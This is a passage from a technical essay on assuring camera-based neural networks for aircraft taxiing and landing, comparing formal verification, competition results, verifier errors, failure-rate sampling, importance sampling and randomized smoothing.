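The engineer can learn very little about rare conditions from this test. If low sun on a wet runway occurs in one run in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 runs includes it, and the proof could then score 100% without covering any such image. The engineer would need 2,995 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the condition once. To show that the proof covers at least 95% of these images, the engineer would need 59 successes in a row, which would take about 59,000 random runs.

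Taxiing on 59 wet evenings would provide the same evidence. The engineer should therefore sample each declared condition separately. Positions far from the centreline also need their own samples, because pilots rarely taxi 8 m away from it, where a wrong command is most dangerous. The engineer cannot deliberately sample conditions that nobody has thought of. The only evidence about those is the overall limit of 1% on the failure rate, which still allows the network to fail every time in a condition that occurs in one run in 200.

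### What result would settle the question

For a given aircraft, the most informative test would use whole runs instead of single photographs. The engineer would first fix the verified ranges, then use the controller and the equations of motion to calculate how long the aircraft can tolerate commands outside them. A run would pass if no stretch of uncovered images lasted longer than this limit. The runs would have to take place after the proof was complete, in every declared condition and on every part of the taxiway, including near the edges.

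With 59 passes and no failures in a condition, the engineer could claim with 95% confidence that the proof covers at least 95% of runs in that condition, apart from stretches the aircraft can tolerate. Claiming 99.9% coverage with the same confidence would take 2,995 passes and no failures. Showing that the proof does not cover a condition takes much less data. If the same wet taxiway repeatedly produces long stretches of commands outside the verified ranges, the proof does not cover that condition, whatever the results in other conditions. The engineer can then add wet taxiways to the input set or exclude them. Either way, the photographs that revealed the problem have helped define the set, so the next test needs new ones.

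## Proof for every case or a measured failure probability

Adding wet taxiways to the input set makes it more like what the camera will record, but it also gives the verifier more to prove. If the proof then fails, the engineer can either prove a property for a narrower set or measure how often the network fails on the wider set.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* describes statistical guarantees as weaker than formal ones. This is true when both cover the same set of images, because a proof excludes every failure and a sample can miss some, but the two methods seldom cover the same set. A few thousand simulated landings can sample a whole approach cone in many kinds of weather, while the proofs in that paper covered one camera movement at a time and succeeded for only 1% of runway images at 1 degree of rotation.

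### Why proofs fail on larger sets

The gap between the range a verifier computes and the true range can grow with every layer. Suppose a layer takes two numbers *x* and *y* and outputs (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], range arithmetic gives about [−1.41, 1.41] for each output. A second identical layer restores the original *x* and *y*, but range arithmetic now gives [−2, 2]. After 20 such layers, the true range is still [−1, 1], but the computed range is [−1,024, 1,024].

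Verifiers that track linear relationships instead of ranges avoid this loss, but they lose precision at ReLUs that could be either on or off, and a larger input set leaves more ReLUs undecided. For example, a network might have 32 ReLUs whose inputs, for one recorded image, are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a perturbation can move each ReLU's input by up to 0.1, about three ReLUs are undecided, which gives eight on/off combinations. If it can move each input by up to 1, about 22 are undecided, which gives about four million.

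Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but reduces its accuracy. A new benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks trained this way on small colour photographs. The table shows percentages of 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per proof. Pixel values have 256 levels.

| Permitted pixel change | Network | Correct on originals | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
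| 2 levels | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| 2 levels | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| 8 levels | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 levels | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |

Networks trained for the larger set get over 40% of the unaltered photographs wrong. At 2 levels, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved fewer of its images robust, mainly because it timed out more often. The wide network's true share of robust images could be from 60% to 75%, so it may well be the more robust of the two, and an engineer who chose the network with more proofs might pick the worse one.

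### What verifiers can prove today

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on the 2026 benchmarks closest to navigation, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance in generated road images | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
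| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector | 8,112 | Not comparable | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Nine tools settled all 60 cases of the taxiing query, but the network generates and reads an image of only 8 × 16 pixels, and the verifier has just four numbers to vary. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds without any splitting, proved 14 of the 59 true properties. Splitting a range of four inputs takes little enough computation that other tools can prove the rest.

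The camera-motion benchmark has a high success rate because the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees to either side. For a single starting view, it would take 2,000 queries of that size to cover one degree of rotation, 500 to cover one centimetre of movement, and a million to cover every combination of the two. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range, so some of the six counterexamples may be images that no camera position could produce.

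None of the traffic-sign queries ended in a proof. The traffic-sign networks have weights of only +1 or −1, which suits cheap hardware, and the queries allow pixel changes of 1 to 15, apparently in grey levels. Verification was much more successful for the object detector, which takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its property requires only that at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence.

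The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on the image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries let only a single pixel change. It settled 63% of the queries on the far smaller networks in the first table, but the organisers had chosen those queries to include many hard cases.

Progress is quick on some of the harder benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the queries in 2025 on two networks that sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. In 2026 it settled 80%. The taxiing and camera-motion benchmarks were already at 99% or more in 2025, so they can no longer measure improvement. Benchmarks with larger movements and larger images would be a better test.

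### When a verifier is wrong

A bug in a verification tool can lead it to report a false proof. In 2026 the organisers marked at least one answer as wrong for eight of the thirteen tools. This count includes both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous. Agate, an unfinished tool with 955 wrong answers, had a bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

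A case from 2025 is more worrying. On 200 queries about colour photographs, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. When the organisers rescored the main track with a small allowance for rounding in counterexamples, they marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If NNV used that mode here, the contest counted statistical claims as proofs.

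SobolBox illustrates the difference between sampling and proof. It tries many inputs, refines the most extreme results, and declares a property true if it finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. On the taxiing benchmark, which has four inputs, it got all 60 answers right in both years. On a 2025 benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, it declared 795 of 1,080 properties true, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of SobolBox's declarations were false. A good search can be nearly as reliable as a proof when few inputs vary, but it can be much less reliable when many do.

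Agreement between tools can't catch every false proof. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries on two small vision transformers, while the next best tool reported 123. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark mostly leaves out queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers' long-term remedy is to require a written proof that a separate program can check. An engineer would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

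Rounding leaves another gap in a proof, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the vehicle's computer rounds every result. The organisers found in 2025 that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For a steering network, a small margin in the output property should cover these differences.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Measuring a failure rate requires no access to the network's weights and works at any image size. The equation used for the 300 taxi photographs, (1 − *q*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, gives the highest failure rate *q* that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with *n* independent trials and no failures. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = −3.0, and for small *q* the logarithm is almost exactly −*q*, so

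*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three thousand flawless landings therefore show a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. The usual aviation target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating it takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

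Less strict targets are also hard to demonstrate. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this takes three million hours of driving without an accident, or about eight years for 100 cars driving ten hours a day. They point out that collecting this data would require running unverified vehicles for a long time, and conclude that engineers have to break the target down into requirements on the sensors, actuators and control system.

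Simulated trials take far less time than real ones. If one simulated landing takes a second of computing, a thousand machines can run three billion of them in five weeks. The accuracy of the resulting failure estimate then depends on how closely the simulated landings match real ones. If the simulator omits a condition that occurs in one real landing in 10,000, and the network always fails in that condition, three billion simulated landings without a failure would suggest a failure rate of one in a billion, but the real rate would be 100,000 times higher.

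### Searching for failures and weighting them

Random trials waste most of their effort on conditions the network handles easily. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a more economical method and applies it to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images. It needs to know only whether each run failed:

1. Run the simulator at a few operating conditions and record which runs fail.
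2. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the probability of failure at every condition, including untried ones.
3. Choose the next conditions to simulate. Some choices explore untried regions, some sharpen the boundary between success and failure, and others look inside regions where failure is likely.
4. Repeat, then estimate the overall failure probability by *importance sampling*.

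Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose a narrow range of sun angles occurs in one landing in 10,000, and the network fails in half of those landings and nowhere else. The true failure rate is one in 20,000, and 1,000 ordinary random landings have a 95% chance of showing no failure at all. If the engineer instead draws half of the 1,000 landings from the narrow range, about 250 fail. Each counts with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

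250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005,

which is the right answer, and chance will usually shift it by no more than about a tenth. Ordinary sampling would need several million landings to be as precise.

The result is an estimate, so "certified" here doesn't mean proven. If the search never tries the narrow range of sun angles, the surrogate may predict success there and the estimate will be zero. The paper finds that combining the ways of choosing the next condition uncovers more failures and reduces the error, which makes such a miss less likely but still possible. The estimate also weights each condition by how often the engineer assumes it occurs. If low sun is three times as common at the airport as assumed, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

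### Certificates from random camera movements

*Random smoothing* gives a guarantee that is partly proved and partly statistical. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, who proposed the competition's camera-motion benchmark, have used it to certify image classifiers against camera movement. To handle a camera that may turn to the side, the program turns the view by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It runs the network on each resulting view and uses the most common label in place of the network's answer on the original view.

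Suppose the network gives the right label on a share *p* of the random views, with *p* above one half. In the least favourable case, all its errors lie at one end of the bell curve. If the real camera turns towards that end, the errors make up a growing share of the votes. They reach half when the camera has turned by

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. For every smaller turn, the right label keeps its majority.

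Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 1 degree and the network labels all 1,000 random views correctly. Then, with 99.9% confidence, *p* is at least 0.993 and the certificate covers every turn of up to 2.46 degrees. If the network labels only 900 views correctly, the certificate covers turns of up to about 1.1 degrees. Both figures are thousands of times the competition's rotation limit, because the method doesn't have to bound anything inside the network.

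"Certified" here means that no angle within the limit can change the result of the vote, unless the sample was misleading. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network on its own, so the vehicle has to run the vote too. At 30 frames a second and 1,000 views per frame, this takes 30,000 runs of the network every second. With 99.9% confidence per frame, misleading samples could make an average of up to about 108 of the 108,000 certificates issued in an hour wrong.

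The argument also requires that rotating a view by one angle and then another gives exactly the same image as rotating it once by their sum. This is only approximately true of a recorded photograph, because each rotation interpolates pixel values and leaves gaps at the edge. The dataset behind the camera-motion benchmark avoids the problem by using dense three-dimensional scans of rooms, from which a program can compute each view directly, but few airports have such scans. A stable vote, like any requirement for an unchanged output, also suits labels better than positions or headings.

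### Matching the guarantee to the hazard

A failure probability is the natural measure for hazards that arise by chance, such as sensor noise and weather. Requiring a proof for every case can make a good network look bad. In the earlier example of a camera-noise ball, the worst image, which no camera would ever record, moved a simple network's output by 600 standard deviations.

A measured failure probability is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker. If one sticker pattern in a billion makes a network misread a taxiway sign, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it and use it every time. A proof that the network reads the sign correctly with any sticker up to a given size rules out such attacks within that limit. The proof does not cover larger stickers, so the limit should be based on what a person could attach without anyone noticing.

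Wear starts by chance, but its effects persist. If one aircraft in 10,000 has a camera mount so loose that the network fails on every landing, the fleet's average failure rate of one in 10,000 greatly understates the risk to that aircraft's passengers. Maintenance staff can measure the looseness and ground any aircraft above, say, half a degree. A proof for every angle up to half a degree then covers each aircraft that passes inspection, however the looseness varies across the fleet. Of the three hazards, this is probably the one where current verifiers could be most useful, because the set has only one parameter and maintenance staff enforce its limit.

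### Combining proofs and trials

The simplest combination divides the operating conditions in two. A verifier proves what it can, and random trials cover the remainder. If a proof excludes failure inside the proved part,

P(failure) = P(outside the proved part) × P(failure, given outside).

Suppose weather and flight records show that the proved part contains 99% of landings. If an engineer simulates 3,000 landings drawn only from the other 1% and none fails, the failure rate among those landings is at most one in a thousand, so the overall rate is at most one in 100,000. The same 3,000 trials spread over all conditions would have shown only that the overall rate is at most one in a thousand. For a target of one in a billion, testing only the unproved 1% reduces the number of trials needed from three billion to 30 million, which a simulator can feasibly run. The 99% figure needs its own evidence,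 because if the true figure is 98%, the bound on the overall failure rate doubles.

Each trial in a statistical test can also be an attempted proof. The engineer draws a landing condition at random, then uses a verifier to check whether *any* camera turn of up to half a degree makes the network fail in it. If 300 random conditions all yield proofs, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of conditions are safe against every such turn. The guarantee is statistical for weather but worst-case for camera turns caused by a loose mount. Undecided queries count as failures, so a slow verifier can make the result too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The models built from measured error tables, described earlier, instead combine proof and statistics by putting observed error rates into a formal model of the vehicle.

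Both combinations still rely on simulated or computed images. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* suggests selecting a representative set of conditions that the search found safe, running test flights in them, and comparing the network's outputs in flight with its outputs in the simulator. Including some conditions close to the predicted failure boundary would make sense, because a small difference between real and simulated images matters most there.
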